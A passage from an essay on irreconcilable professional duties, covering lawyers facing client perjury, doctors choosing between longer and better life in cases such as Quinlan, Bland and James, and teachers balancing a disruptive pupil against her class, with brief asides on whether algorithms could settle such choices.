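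The narrative approach only partly fulfills each duty. The jury still hears the lie, and the judge may infer from the lawyer's sudden silence that the client is lying. The governors of the D.C. Bar thought the approach came close to disclosing the perjury, and in 1986 they proposed a rule much like Freedman's. The D.C. Court of Appeals rejected their proposal and chose the narrative approach.

The American Bar Association takes a stricter position. Under its Model Rule 3.3, reproduced in the Bradford Tax Institute's *Rule 3.3*, a lawyer must not offer evidence that he knows to be false. If he learns that evidence he has already offered is false, he must take reasonable steps to correct it, including telling the court if necessary. These duties apply even if he learned the truth from the client in confidence. The lawyer in the clothing case would have to keep the client from testifying to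 the lie, and if the client told it anyway, might have to inform the judge. However, a comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch explains that some courts require lawyers to let an accused person testify, or give a narrative, even when they know the testimony will be false, and that this requirement takes precedence over the rule.

New York combines the last two approaches. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) contain the same duty to disclose, along with a comment that a defence lawyer "may have the option" of a narrative, possibly with the court's approval. The comment is only guidance, since the courts adopted the rules but not the comments, as the association's *Professional Standards* page explains. Support for the option comes instead from cases such as *People v. DePallo* (2001). A teenager on trial for the murder of a 71-year-old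 man testified that he had spent the whole evening at home, although his blood and fingerprints were in the victim's home. As Gillers recalled the case, the client testified in narrative form, the lawyer revealed the perjury and New York's highest court approved.

| Response | What the jury hears | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examination (Freedman) | The lie, with the lawyer's questions and argument behind it | Candour |
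| Narrative (District of Columbia, and an option in New York) | The lie, in the client's own words | Part of candour, part of confidentiality and some of the lawyer's help |
| Refusal or disclosure (Model Rule 3.3) | No lie if the lawyer can prevent it, and possibly a correction if not | Confidentiality, and perhaps the client's openness |

Gillers thinks the narrative approach makes no sense. If the lawyer knows that the client will lie, the client should not tell the lie in any form. If the lawyer does not know, the client deserves a normal examination and a closing speech that uses his evidence. The criticism is logically fair, but a court that cannot be sure whether a lawyer knows might still prefer a compromise to the risk of silencing an honest defendant.

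### Would clients stop confiding in their lawyers?

Freedman's case for ordinary examination depends largely on predictions about behaviour. He argues that if lawyers may have to report perjury, they ought to warn clients of this at the first interview, and some clients will then withhold information that could have helped them. Lawyers will also lose the chance to talk clients out of lying, so courts may hear more perjury. Roy Simon (2009), in *Simon on New Rules*, a commentary on New York's rules, accepts that mandatory disclosure may well make defendants trust their lawyers less.

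Gillers replies that clients already understand that a lawyer cannot break the law for them. Even under Freedman's proposal, a lawyer apparently could not use a forged document or call a bribed alibi witness, and Freedman does not ask lawyers to warn clients about those limits. Freedman would also break a client's confidence to save a life, to avoid a trial before a corrupt judge or jury, or to defend himself against formal charges of misconduct. He would not warn clients about these exceptions, because they arise so rarely that a warning would do more harm than good. Gillers asks why the same reasoning does not apply to perjury, since lawyers seldom know for certain that a client will lie.

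This is a serious difficulty for Freedman, though not a decisive one. Most defendants rarely think about corrupt juries, but one who is planning a false alibi has an obvious reason to wonder what his lawyer will do about it. So a rule that seldom applies could still influence what he says.

Freedman also predicts that lawyers will protect themselves by not finding out too much. Gillers agrees that deliberate ignorance hurts clients, but calls it "akin to blackmail" to say that lawyers must be free to assist perjury before they will do their jobs properly. He would discipline lawyers who can be proved to have avoided the facts, but proof is likely to be scarce because an unasked question leaves little trace. The main harm also falls on the client, who may not even know that the lawyer missed something useful. Gillers therefore explains who is to blame better than he explains how to protect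 the client.

He is more persuasive about the limits Freedman sets. Freedman would let a lawyer present a client's perjury when the worst penalty is a $250 fine, but his argument does not cover a lawyer for a parent fighting to keep a child. Freedman's argument also includes a defendant's mother but not a brother. The argument from trust is much weaker once the lie has been told. A duty to correct past perjury would make a client less candid only if he held back facts now in case he later lied and his lawyer found out.

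Neither side had figures on how often any of this happens. Gillers remarked that we can never know whether Freedman's rule would produce more accurate verdicts. In the discussion after his paper, Ellen Yaroshefsky, an adviser to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, said that 95% to 98% of clients plead guilty and that few of the rest testify. She thought so few cases remained that the rules should leave them to the lawyer's best judgment. Gillers worried that lawyers with that freedom might come to treat perjury as one more legitimate tactic.

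### Whether a rule dissolves the conflict

Some duties of candour leave a lawyer little room for judgment. Rule 3.3 also covers legal authority, meaning the precedents and statutes that bind a court. The Missouri Supreme Court's version, *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985), requires a lawyer to tell the court about any authority from the controlling jurisdiction that he knows to be directly against his client, if the other side has not mentioned it. The D.C. Bar's rule is narrower and applies only if the authority is also decisive on some question in the case.

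Suppose a lawyer wants to exclude a bag of drugs from evidence because the police opened it without a warrant, and she knows that the state's highest court has approved an identical search. She must cite that decision. Lawyers can disagree about whether a precedent is directly adverse, but the law is public, so citing it reveals no secret. She can still argue that her client's case is different or that the precedent is wrong. Even if he loses, she has not breached any duty to him.

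Burger thought the rule against perjury was just as clear-cut. If loyalty covers only lawful help, Robinson breached no duty by refusing to help Whiteside lie. That argument works well against helping with a planned lie, and Gillers observes that even Freedman does not claim clients have a right to commit perjury. The argument is weaker once the client has lied. In *Nix*, Burger held that confidentiality covers a client's admission of guilt but not an announced plan to commit a future crime. A client who admits to his lawyer that he lied yesterday is confessing to a past crime, so a lawyer who tells the judge reveals something that confidentiality would ordinarily protect.

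The New York State Bar Association acknowledges in its comment that disclosure can leave the client feeling betrayed, lose him the case and perhaps expose him to prosecution for perjury. It justifies disclosure by arguing that silence would be worse, because a client who could count on it could force the lawyer to take part in a fraud. That is a reason to put candour first, but it does not show that the lawyer owed the client nothing. Lawyers who comply may well be left with moral residue.

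New York's history also suggests that the ranking is a choice. As Simon explains, the state's old code required a lawyer to report a client's fraud on the court unless the information was a confidence or secret. It nearly always was, so in practice confidentiality prevailed over candour. The rules that took effect in 2009 reversed the order. In the terms of Wendel's pluralism, the state chose to give candour more weight, without having discovered anything new about what either duty required.

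The rules therefore give lawyers an answer without removing the conflict. They put one duty above another and leave a real duty unmet, so by the earlier test for intractability they do not count against Pasquale. But they weaken the further idea that someone must settle such conflicts case by case, because once a state has ranked the duties, an individual lawyer is not free to rank them differently.

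### What lawyers still have to judge

England also ranks the duties, putting the duty to the court first. But a ranking matters only once the lawyer knows that the evidence is false. In the discussion with Gillers, Freedman said that British barristers had been told that they do not know a client is lying as long as the client has given them inconsistent stories. He thought American lawyers could avoid knowing in a similar way, saying that "you never have to know" because of how Rule 3.3 defines knowledge.

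Simon distinguishes three states of mind under the rule. A lawyer who knows that testimony will be false must not present it in the ordinary way, whoever the witness is. A lawyer who only reasonably believes it will be false may refuse to call most witnesses, but must let a criminal defendant testify. A lawyer who merely suspects it will be false may call the witness and let the jury decide. A criminal defendant can therefore testify with his lawyer's full help unless the lawyer knows the testimony will be false.

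Courts disagree on where that line is. One federal appeals court required a "firm factual basis", while Delaware's highest court required knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. Wisconsin's normally requires that the client has told the lawyer directly that he intends to lie. Even *Nix* was less clear than it looks, since Whiteside's first statement had mentioned a pistol. Justice John Paul Stevens warned in his opinion, also on FindLaw, that an honest witness may later remember details he had overlooked.

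Whether a client will lie is a question of fact, so the Susskinds' argument about uncertainty is somewhat persuasive here. A tool that detected lies more reliably than lawyers do would make this part of the job easier, but it would not settle how certain a lawyer should have to be. Suppose lawyers are 90% sure that each of 100 clients will lie, and that their estimates are accurate. If 90% counts as knowledge, they will keep out 90 lies and prevent 10 honest people from telling the jury what happened. If it does not, all 100 will testify. The choice depends on how much perjury a court should tolerate to protect an honest defendant.

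Lawyers may also apply the standard unequally. Freedman claimed that every lawyer who had decided that a client was committing perjury was a public defender or a court-appointed lawyer, typically with a client from a minority group. He was speaking off the cuff and gave no count, and it would take surveys to establish what lawyers actually do. But the risk is real, because lawyers have a reason to give paying clients the benefit of the doubt.

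A lawyer who knows that a client intends to lie must decide how hard to press him. Gillers suggests warning him about cross-examination, refusing to help him prepare the lie and pointing out that the judge may hold the lie against him at sentencing. Robinson went further by threatening to tell the court. One appeals judge who sided with him still thought the warning might have been "strident". In an earlier case, *Wilcox*, a defence lawyer told the judge that she believed her client would lie, and threatened to withdraw mid-trial. The client did not testify. The appeals court found no evidence that he had intended to lie, and held that she had violated his right to a lawyer's assistance.

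Persuasion can also turn into coaching. Freedman described a training video in which a client who has said for months that he was several feet from the victim lets slip that he pushed the victim into the water. For the sake of the exercise, Freedman held back the reply he had in mind, which was to say he wasn't sure what the client meant, explain that he would have to tell the judge about any lie, and invite the client to start again. A lawyer might say the same words either to clear up real confusion or to help the client take back a confession.

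Deciding whether to withdraw also takes judgment. In the clothing case, the D.C. Bar called the facts "close". A new lawyer would have needed time to prepare, and the client would have spent that time in jail. The committee doubted that this harm alone was serious enough, but concluded that the lawyer did not have to seek to withdraw so close to trial. Simon thinks withdrawal solves little, because it hands the problem to another lawyer, whom the client may deceive more skilfully. Withdrawal may also expose the client, because when a lawyer asks to leave for "professional considerations", an experienced judge may guess why.

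Whether withdrawing from a case ends a lawyer's duty to remedy a fraud depends on the jurisdiction. It does in the District of Columbia, but the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* advises that the duty continues until the proceeding is over, even if the lawyer learns of the fraud only after leaving the case.

A lawyer who has to disclose must still decide how much to reveal. On facts like those in *DePallo*, Simon would tell the judge, out of the jury's hearing, only that the client's testimony was partly false. The judge could then order the lawyer to say more. Maryland's rule, reproduced in *Candor Toward the Tribunal*, lets a defence lawyer stay silent about an accused client's perjury if he reasonably believes that disclosure would jeopardize the client's constitutional rights. Courts and scholars have argued for decades about which rights those are, and Maryland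 leaves each defence lawyer to form a reasonable view.

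## Doctors: longer life or better life

Suppose a 71-year-old woman, Helen, learns that her leukaemia has returned. Her doctors could give her another round of intensive chemotherapy, which would keep her in hospital for weeks and has a one in ten chance of producing a remission. If it works, she may live two more years. If it fails, she will probably die on the ward within about a month. Without the chemotherapy, she can expect to live about three months, mostly at home, with nurses visiting to control her pain.

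The patient's doctors have a duty to prolong her life and a duty to relieve her suffering, and neither course fully satisfies both. Unlike a lawyer with conflicting duties to a client and the court, they owe both duties to the same person. As long as she can think and speak for herself, she can settle much of the conflict by deciding what matters more to her.

### Refusing, demanding and describing

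Helen's strongest power is to refuse treatment. In the House of Lords case *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), Lord Goff explained that doctors must respect an adult patient's refusal of life-prolonging treatment, "however unreasonably" the patient refuses, and even if they think it is against the patient's interests. Helen can also refuse in advance, because in England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance decision binding on doctors. The Act also lets her appoint someone to decide for her if she loses capacity, although that person can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly says so.

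All 50 American states have similar laws, according to the bioethicist Robert Olick in Religion Unplugged's *50 Years After Quinlan*, but many people never use them. In a 2020 University of Michigan study that Olick cites, 59% of adults aged 50 to 80 had discussed their wishes with a relative or another trusted person, and fewer than half had completed a planning document.

Helen has no matching power to demand a particular treatment, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). If her doctors think the chemotherapy would do her more harm than good, they do not have to offer it, so their discretion starts before she hears her options.

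It continues in how they describe those options. "One patient in ten goes into remission" and "nine in ten die on the ward" may both be true of the same treatment. Going home sounds like abandonment if the doctor contrasts "treatment" with "stopping treatment", and like a gift if the doctor contrasts "more time in hospital" with "time at home". No description is perfectly neutral, because the doctor has to mention something first and say what would count as success. Two conscientious doctors could leave Helen with different impressions without telling her anything false.

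### What a QALY can settle

Health economists have a way of putting longer life and better life on one scale. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is death:

QALYs = years lived × quality weight

If a patient's health changes, the economist works out each period separately and adds the results. Suppose a patient can have either ten months with the side effects of further treatment, weighted at 0.4, or six months in greater comfort, weighted at 0.8.

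| Course | Time | Quality weight | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further treatment | 10 months | 0.4 | 10/12 × 0.4 = 0.33 |
| Comfort care | 6 months | 0.8 | 6/12 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

Comfort care scores higher. Let *q* be the weight for life during treatment. The two courses score equally when 10*q* = 6 × 0.8, which makes *q* 0.48, and the longer life scores higher when *q* is above that. The result therefore depends on whether those ten months deserve a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, which nobody can determine from a scan.

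The weights usually come from surveys. In one common method, researchers ask people how many years of full health they would accept in exchange for ten years in a particular condition. Someone who answers "four" gives that condition a weight of 0.4. The researchers then average the answers across a large sample.

Economists built the measure to help health services divide a fixed budget, and averages suit that job. A service that has to compare a cancer drug with a hip operation needs to count a given gain in health the same way whoever receives it. But an average can be wrong for an individual patient. Suppose half the people in a survey gave life with the side effects a weight of 0.2 and the other half gave it 0.6. The average is 0.4, a weight that nobody in the survey chose. At that weight, ten months of treatment are worth four months of full health, and comfort care is worth 4.8, so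 the formula favours comfort care. For the people who answered 0.6, treatment is worth six months and is the better choice.

The formula also gives every month the same weight. A patient whose first grandchild is due in eight months may care far more about living to see the birth than about the total.

Helen's choice also depends on the chance of remission. Suppose she gives time at home or in remission a weight of 0.7, and time dying on the ward 0.1. Three months at home are then worth 2.1 months of full health. Chemotherapy offers a 10% chance of 24 months in remission and a 90% chance of one month dying on the ward, which together are worth about 1.8 months, so she should go home. But if the chance of remission were about 12%, the two options would be equal, and at 15% chemotherapy would be clearly better.

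A program that could tell whether her chance was 10% or 15% would therefore help her a great deal. But the answer also depends on her weights. If she gave those three months at home a weight of 0.5, chemotherapy would be the better choice even with a 10% chance.

Some apparent conflicts also disappear once the facts are clearer. Palliative care, which treats symptoms such as pain and breathlessness, can start while a patient is still having treatment for the disease. If it helped Helen eat, sleep and get through the chemotherapy, it might give her a longer life as well as a better one. A doctor who asked her to choose between the two would have given her a false choice.

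### When the patient cannot speak

If Helen were unconscious and had left no instructions, someone else would have to choose. The first famous case of this kind was the New Jersey Supreme Court's *In re Quinlan* (1976). One night in April 1975, Karen Quinlan stopped breathing for at least two 15-minute periods, for reasons that remained unclear. She never regained awareness, and a respirator kept her breathing. Doctors tried to wean her off it but gave up. Experts thought she would probably die soon after it was removed.

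Karen Ann Quinlan's father, Joseph, asked a court to make him her guardian, with the power to have her respirator removed. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor, the state of New Jersey and her court-appointed guardian all opposed him. The doctors believed that removing it would violate medical standards, and the trial judge left the decision with them.

The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result. It held that the constitutional right of privacy includes a right to refuse treatment, and that Quinlan did not lose this right by losing the ability to use it. The court thought the state's interest in preserving life weakens as treatment becomes more invasive and the prognosis worsens. Friends reported that Quinlan had said she disliked the idea of such treatment, but the court found her remarks too remote and impersonal to show what she would have chosen. It therefore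 let her family use their best judgment about what she would want.

Before the family could act, her doctors had to conclude that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", and the hospital's ethics committee had to agree. If both did, nobody who took part would face civil or criminal liability. The judges worried that fear of lawsuits and prosecution was distorting doctors' judgment, and they liked the idea of a committee partly because it offered a "diffusion of professional responsibility".

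This is awkward for Pasquale's claim that societies insist on a human who answers directly for such choices. The court wanted humans to decide, but it divided the decision among a family, doctors and a committee, and protected all of them from legal blame. It gave up some answerability because it expected people to judge better without fear of it.

Everyone in court had argued about whether to let Quinlan die to free her from the respirator, but the forecast that she would die without it was wrong. Olick recounts that her doctors took it away for longer and longer periods until she could breathe on her own. Her Catholic parents regarded the feeding tube as ordinary care and never asked for its removal. She died of pneumonia in 1985, nine years after the judgment.

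### Anthony Bland

In the *Bland* case, the courts had to decide whether doctors could stop feeding a patient, a question the Quinlans had avoided. Anthony Bland was 17 when he was crushed in the Hillsborough football stadium disaster of April 1989. Lack of oxygen destroyed the parts of his brain responsible for consciousness. He could breathe, but he could not see, hear or feel anything, and he was fed through a tube in his nose. His consultant, Dr Howe, concluded within months that Bland would never improve. A coroner warned Howe that he might face prosecution if he withdrew treatment, so the hospital trust asked the courts to declare that withdrawing it would be lawful. Bland's parents supported the request. The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that withdrawing treatment would be murder.

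In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Hoffmann described the case as a value conflict. The sanctity of life counted against letting Bland die. Respect for him as an individual counted in favour, and so did self-determination, because Hoffmann thought Bland would probably have chosen to die. "There is no formula for reconciling this conflict of principles," he wrote, and he quoted Isaiah Berlin, whose pluralism Wendel later applied to lawyers. Hoffmann rejected one barrister's suggestion that respect for life and concern for its quality were complementary, calling it "rhetoric intended to dull the pain of having to choose".

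The House of Lords reached the same result for a different reason. Lord Goff thought there was nothing to weigh, because Bland was permanently unconscious and treatment gave him no benefit. In his view, a doctor has to weigh burdens against benefits when a conscious patient's treatment is painful and the life it offers is poor, but Bland's doctors had no duty to continue treatment. The two judges agreed about every medical fact but disagreed about whether the case involved a conflict.

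Goff also insisted that the right question was whether prolonging Bland's life by this treatment would be in his best interests, not whether dying would be. On this framing, doctors must justify continuing the treatment rather than stopping it. Doctors normally need consent to put a tube into someone's body, so if the treatment no longer benefits a patient who cannot consent, they have no right to carry on.

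That reasoning allowed doctors to withdraw the tube but not to give a lethal injection, which remained murder. Lord Mustill accepted the distinction as existing law but called it "morally and intellectually dubious". Hoffmann defended the absolute ban on killing a patient but acknowledged that it can conflict with kindness when someone is in agony. He said English law put the ban first when the two conflicted. As with the rules on client perjury, this ranking did not remove the conflict.

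The judges were less united about who should decide. Goff thought that courts should state the principles and doctors should decide individual cases, following responsible medical opinion. Mustill agreed that doctors' views should govern the diagnosis and the prognosis. He suggested that the rest of the decision is "ethical, not medical", and he saw no logical reason for doctors' opinions to be decisive there. Hoffmann said that when the facts were undisputed, the question needed no medical expertise. If Mustill and Hoffmann are right, medical knowledge alone cannot justify letting either a doctor or a machine make these decisions.

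None of them treated it as a question of value for money. The trust had asked the courts to assume that its resources were unlimited. Hoffmann observed that a health authority might one day decide to spend the money on other patients, but he thought such choices belonged to the authority, not to judges. A QALY calculation would be relevant to that decision, but the courts had to decide what was best for Bland.

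### David James and the patient's point of view

Most patients who cannot decide for themselves are not like Bland. David James had spent more than 50 years as a professional musician. He went into hospital in May 2012, aged about 68, caught an infection and became dependent on a ventilator. Over the next few months he had a stroke, a cardiac arrest and repeated organ failure. By July his doctors thought he could no longer make decisions about his treatment. Yet he recognized his wife and son, kissed his wife, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper and seemed to enjoy videos on his son's phone.

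The hospital wanted to continue his existing treatment but asked for permission to withhold three others if he got worse: powerful drugs to raise his blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and resuscitation if his heart stopped. All three were invasive, and resuscitation can break ribs. His doctors all opposed giving them. His family pointed out that he had survived every infection so far, and they believed he would want to fight on, as he had against cancer.

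The judge had to decide what was in James's best interests, the legal standard for treating patients who cannot make the decision themselves. The Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider all the relevant circumstances, including the patient's past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them, and the views of relatives and carers. The decision-maker must not be motivated by a desire to bring about death. The Act does not specify how much weight each consideration should get.

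The lawyers for both sides wrote an agreed list of considerations and disagreed only about how much weight to give each. The points in favour of treatment were that life is valuable in itself, that James took pleasure in his, and that he would probably want treatment "up to the point where it became hopeless". His family did not think he had reached that point, and it would be wrong for him to die amid bitterness and grievance. The points against were that he was severely and permanently damaged and that each setback left him weaker. The treatments might not work, would be extremely hard to endure, and might lead to a prolonged and undignified death.

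Mr Justice Peter Jackson refused the hospital's request in December 2012, giving great weight to James's close family life. James then deteriorated sharply. The Court of Appeal heard new evidence 15 days after the original hearing and ruled for the hospital. James died on 31 December. His widow took the case to the Supreme Court so that it could settle the law.

Under the Act's code of practice, life-sustaining treatment may not be in a patient's best interests if it is "futile" or offers no prospect of "recovery", and much of the argument concerned those two words. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Alan Ward had called treatment futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or relieving the underlying illness. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, thought this set the goal too high, since treatment can benefit a patient without affecting the disease. By "recovery" she meant a return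 to a quality of life that the patient would regard as worthwhile.

An independent specialist's first report in the case shows why the choice of goal matters. He advised against continuing even James's existing treatment, because James would never function as a musician again. His diagnosis was sound and matched that of the other doctors, but he had treated one thing that made James's life worthwhile as the only one. He later withdrew this advice, but the judge gave his opinion no extra weight.

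Lady Hale also held that a judge who is unsure what a patient wants should not ask what a reasonable person would choose, because the test is meant to consider matters from the patient's own point of view. Her reasoning parallels the objection to using an average quality weight for one patient. However, a patient's wishes do not automatically prevail, partly because even patients who can speak for themselves do not always get what they want.

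Lady Hale agreed with Jackson's approach but not with all of his conclusions. She would probably have ruled out resuscitation from the start, because it might have left James even more disabled. She did not treat this as a reason to overturn his decision. In a case this sensitive, she wrote, an appeal court should be very slow to conclude that a judge was wrong, whichever way the decision went. The law therefore accepts that two judges may apply the test properly and reach different answers. That is strong support for Pasquale's first claim, although a monist could reply that one of the two was simply mistaken and nobody could tell which. (She upheld the Court of Appeal's order too, because James's condition had changed so much by the time it ruled.)

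### Whose weights count?

In *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others* (2025), the Court of Protection, which hears these cases in England and Wales, applied the test to a patient much like Bland. YD, a 60-year-old man, had a severe brain bleed in October 2024. Repeated assessments indicated that he was in a vegetative state. His doctors wanted to stop his tube feeding. They saw no hope of a functional recovery and thought he would have only negative experiences, possibly for five or six years.

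YD had never said what he would want in this condition, but he had believed for decades in the power of the mind to heal the body. His two partners had known him for 20 and 24 years but learned of each other only when he fell ill. They gave similar accounts of his beliefs, and both thought he would want to go on living. They had noticed small movements that his doctors regarded as reflexes. Mrs Justice Theis accepted the doctors' diagnosis but also accepted that YD would have seen the movements as signs of healing.

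Theis ruled in August 2025 that tube feeding should continue. She placed "greater weight" on YD's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values than his doctors did. The hospital had quoted Lord Goff's view that treatment is futile for an unconscious patient who will never improve. Theis did not consider feeding futile when it kept YD alive, and it was far from clear that he would have seen his life as a burden.

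Goff had found it hard to see how the personality of a patient in a vegetative state could be relevant, but Theis treated it as central. The cases also differed in that Bland's family wanted treatment to end and he had left no comparable evidence of his beliefs. But the change in the law came from Parliament, which had told judges to consider the patient's values, and not from medical knowledge. Theis let those values outweigh the doctors' view of what made treatment worthwhile.

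The same test can lead to the opposite result. Solicitors Journal's *NHS North East London ICB v FHR* reports that in 2026 Mr Justice McKendrick decided tube feeding was no longer in the best interests of a 28-year-old man with a catastrophic brain injury. Even good evidence of a patient's values does not always settle the question. *Testing the limits of best interests*, a commentary by the law firm Hempsons, describes a woman known as QM, who was in worsening pain but had religious objections to withdrawing treatment. The judge, Theis, found the evidence of her beliefs detailed and reliable, but still had to consider her best interests "in the widest sense".

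The Act treats a patient's wishes as one part of the decision, so a system that learned how patients rank what they care about could not settle the decision by applying that ranking alone. Its predictions could give a judge better evidence of those wishes than a relative's memory, but somebody would still have to decide how much the wishes should count against pain or a very small chance of benefit.

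### When doctors say there is nothing to decide

In 2026, a major dispute arose over doctors' power not to offer treatment. Robert Barnor, aged 68, had a series of strokes in April 2025 that left him with extensive brain damage, and he later needed dialysis twice a week. According to the case summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), his doctors unanimously saw no prospect of meaningful neurological recovery. His family believed he was becoming more responsive. On 30 January 2026, his dialysis line became blocked. The doctors decided not to insert another long-term line and told the family this was a clinical decision.

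His daughter applied to the Court of Protection, where Theis refused to let the case proceed. The Court of Appeal reversed her decision on 23 February and sent the case back for a hearing on Barnor's best interests. He died on 27 February, the morning the hearing was due.

Lord Justice Baker, giving the Court of Appeal's reasons, held that every decision about treating an adult who lacks capacity must be made in that patient's best interests. There is no exception for "clinical decisions", as New Law Journal reports, and the trust should have taken the dispute to court without delay. Under the ruling, doctors cannot avoid an argument about values by calling their choice purely technical.

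*Hospital broke the law in withdrawing life-sustaining treatment* (2026), by Christian Concern, a campaign group that sides with the family, gives a less flattering account of how the decision came about. It reports that a specialist advised the trust to call the refusal of treatment a clinical decision and to record it as a team's decision, "so that no single individual finds themselves responsible". If that is accurate, the advice would have used shared responsibility to keep a judge out of the discussion. That is nearly the opposite of its purpose in *Quinlan*, where the New Jersey court wanted a committee to bring more people in.

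The trust has a serious argument. Doctors decide every day not to offer treatments they think would do harm, and they could not ask a judge about each one. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, and the Royal College of Physicians support the trust's appeal, according to Christian Concern's *Supreme Court to hear landmark NHS end-of-life case*. The Court of Appeal also accepted that judges cannot order doctors to act against their professional judgment, so a judge could have found that dialysis was in Barnor's best interests and still been unable to make any doctor provide it. The Supreme Court will hear the case on 12 and 13 January 2027.

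## Teachers: the disruptive student and the rest of the class

A teacher who has to choose between a disruptive student and the rest of the class can't resolve the conflict as a doctor can, by asking a patient which of two goods matters more to her, because each choice puts the burden on different children.

Levinson and Fay (2016), in *Ethics in Everyday Teaching Practice*, describe a choice of this kind. Kate is eight and charming much of the time, but she has a mental illness, and under stress she shrieks, bangs her desk and lashes out. She feels terrible afterwards. Some of her classmates worry about setting her off. After a group of parents complained, the principal told Kate's teacher, Ms. Brown, to remove her before she disrupts the class. Ms. Brown, a veteran special educator, objected, but the principal overruled her. During a lively class debate about how to classify rocks, Kate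 is showing signs of stress.

The cases Levinson uses are fictional but heavily researched, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Case studies help teachers tackle ethical classroom dilemmas*. In this one, Ms. Brown has no good option. If she ends the debate, the other students lose a lesson they are enjoying. If she sends Kate out, Kate loses the lesson and learns that her teacher expects the worst of her. If she carries on, Kate may frighten or hurt someone.

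Ms. Brown owes every child in the class an education and a safe place to get it, and she owes particular care to Kate, who is struggling most. It would be unfair for the other children to keep losing lessons because of a classmate's illness, but also unfair for Kate to lose hers over something she cannot control. The principal's order puts the class first, much as New York put candour ahead of a client's secrets, and it leaves a duty to Kate unmet. Ms. Brown still has some discretion under the order, since she has to judge whether Kate is about to lose control or is only restless.

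### Managing a conflict that comes back

The education scholar Magdalene Lampert (1985), in *How Do Teachers Manage to Teach?*, used two case studies to argue that a teacher is a "dilemma manager" who brokers contradictory interests and learns to cope with continuous conflict. She contrasted this with views of teaching in which teachers choose one side of a dichotomy, meet other people's expectations or apply theories of learning. She doubted that every problem in teaching has a solution, or that knowledge produced outside the classroom is all a teacher needs.

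The conflict is common. *The Timing of School Exclusions and Its Consequences for Peers' Outcomes* (Dorsett, Oppedisano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 government survey in which 76% of teachers in England said that misbehaviour had interrupted at least some of their lessons in the past week. But because the conflict recurs, teachers have an option that the judges in *Bland* did not have. Ms. Brown, who will teach the same children tomorrow, can end the debate today for Kate's sake and hold it again on a morning when Kate is calm or another adult is free to sit with her, so that neither Kate nor the class always loses out. If the class gives way every day, though, she has ranked Kate first without admitting it. Once a pupil is permanently excluded, the teacher can no longer balance the two interests over time.

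Levinson and Fay think teachers tend to keep such struggles private because they fear admitting that they are unsure. Levinson wants education to have its own field of ethics, as law and medicine do, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Education's ethical challenges*. She and Fay propose a method called "phronetic inquiry", from Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. It combines philosophical argument about values, social science and the experience of people who work in schools. For their book *Dilemmas of Educational Ethics*, they asked 36 philosophers, social scientists, educators and policy makers to respond to cases like Kate's. Social scientists can help a good deal with such cases because they have measured some of the harm that each choice does.

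### What a disruptive classmate costs

Carrell, Hoekstra and Kuka (2018), in *The Long-Run Effects of Disruptive Peers*, followed children from elementary schools in a Florida county into their twenties. Simply comparing rowdy and quiet classes would have been misleading, because families choose schools and a child may be rowdy because the classmates are. The economists therefore used court records to find children who were likely to be disruptive for reasons that began outside school. These children came from families in which one member had sought protection from another's violence, and earlier research had shown that such children tend to disrupt their classmates' learning and behaviour.

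They then compared different year groups at the same school. By chance, third grade might include two of these children one year and five the next, while the school and its neighbourhood stayed much the same. If students in the year with five did worse as adults, their classmates are a likely reason. The economists found that having one such classmate in a class of 25 throughout elementary school lowered a child's earnings at ages 24 to 28 by 3%. Each year with that classmate cost the rest of the class about $80,000 in future earnings at present value, or roughly $3,300 for each of the other 24 children.

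An earlier version, Carrell, Hoekstra and Kuka (2016), reports that test scores in the ninth and tenth grades fell by only 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average student down by less than one place in a hundred. Lower scores explained only about 15% of the lost earnings, so the economists suspect that most of the damage was to habits and social skills. White students' earnings fell by about 5%. The estimate for Black students was less than half that, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

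An obvious weakness of the study is that it identifies children by what happened at home, not by how they behaved. Many of them may never have disrupted a lesson. But an experiment in Ecuador, reported in *Disruption in the Classroom* (2025), had a similar result. Schools assigned students to classes at random every year from kindergarten to sixth grade, and children with persistent behavioural problems lowered their classmates' achievement in maths and language.

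It is harder to use the Florida figures to argue for removal. The 2016 version described its estimate, then about $100,000, as what classmates would gain if the disruptive child left for a year. But the economists did not observe any removals, and a child who leaves one class usually joins another, where the new classmates may be harmed instead. Their earlier work also suggests a better remedy. Once a family reported the violence to a court, the harm to classmates' learning disappeared, even though the child had not been sent away. Survey evidence suggests that such reports help to stop the abuse.

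### What a strict school costs

Exclusion can harm students too, but researchers can't measure this harm just by comparing suspended students with others, because the suspended students may already have been heading for trouble. Bacher-Hicks, Billings and Deming (2024) avoided this problem in *The School-to-Prison Pipeline* by studying what happened when a North Carolina school district redrew its school boundaries.

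Charlotte-Mecklenburg had bused students across the district to racially integrate its schools. After a court ended that policy, the district drew new school boundaries in the summer of 2002, often through neighbourhoods. About half of all students changed schools, and children who lived near each other and had attended the same school now went to different ones, some much stricter than others. The economists measured each school's strictness by how many days it had suspended students before the change, after allowing for differences in test scores, race, special needs and other characteristics.

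*Proving the School-to-Prison Pipeline*, published in Education Next, reports results for 26,246 middle-school students. If 100 of these students attended a school stricter than about 84% of the others, instead of an average one, together they would spend about 38 more days suspended each year. By age 21, about three more of them would have an arrest record, in addition to the 19 or so who would have one anyway, and two or three more would have been in jail. About two more would drop out of high school, and about two fewer would go straight to a four-year college. The extra arrests were for offences such as drug crimes, fraud and burglary, not for serious violence. The rise in arrests was larger among Black and Hispanic boys, at 5.4 per 100.

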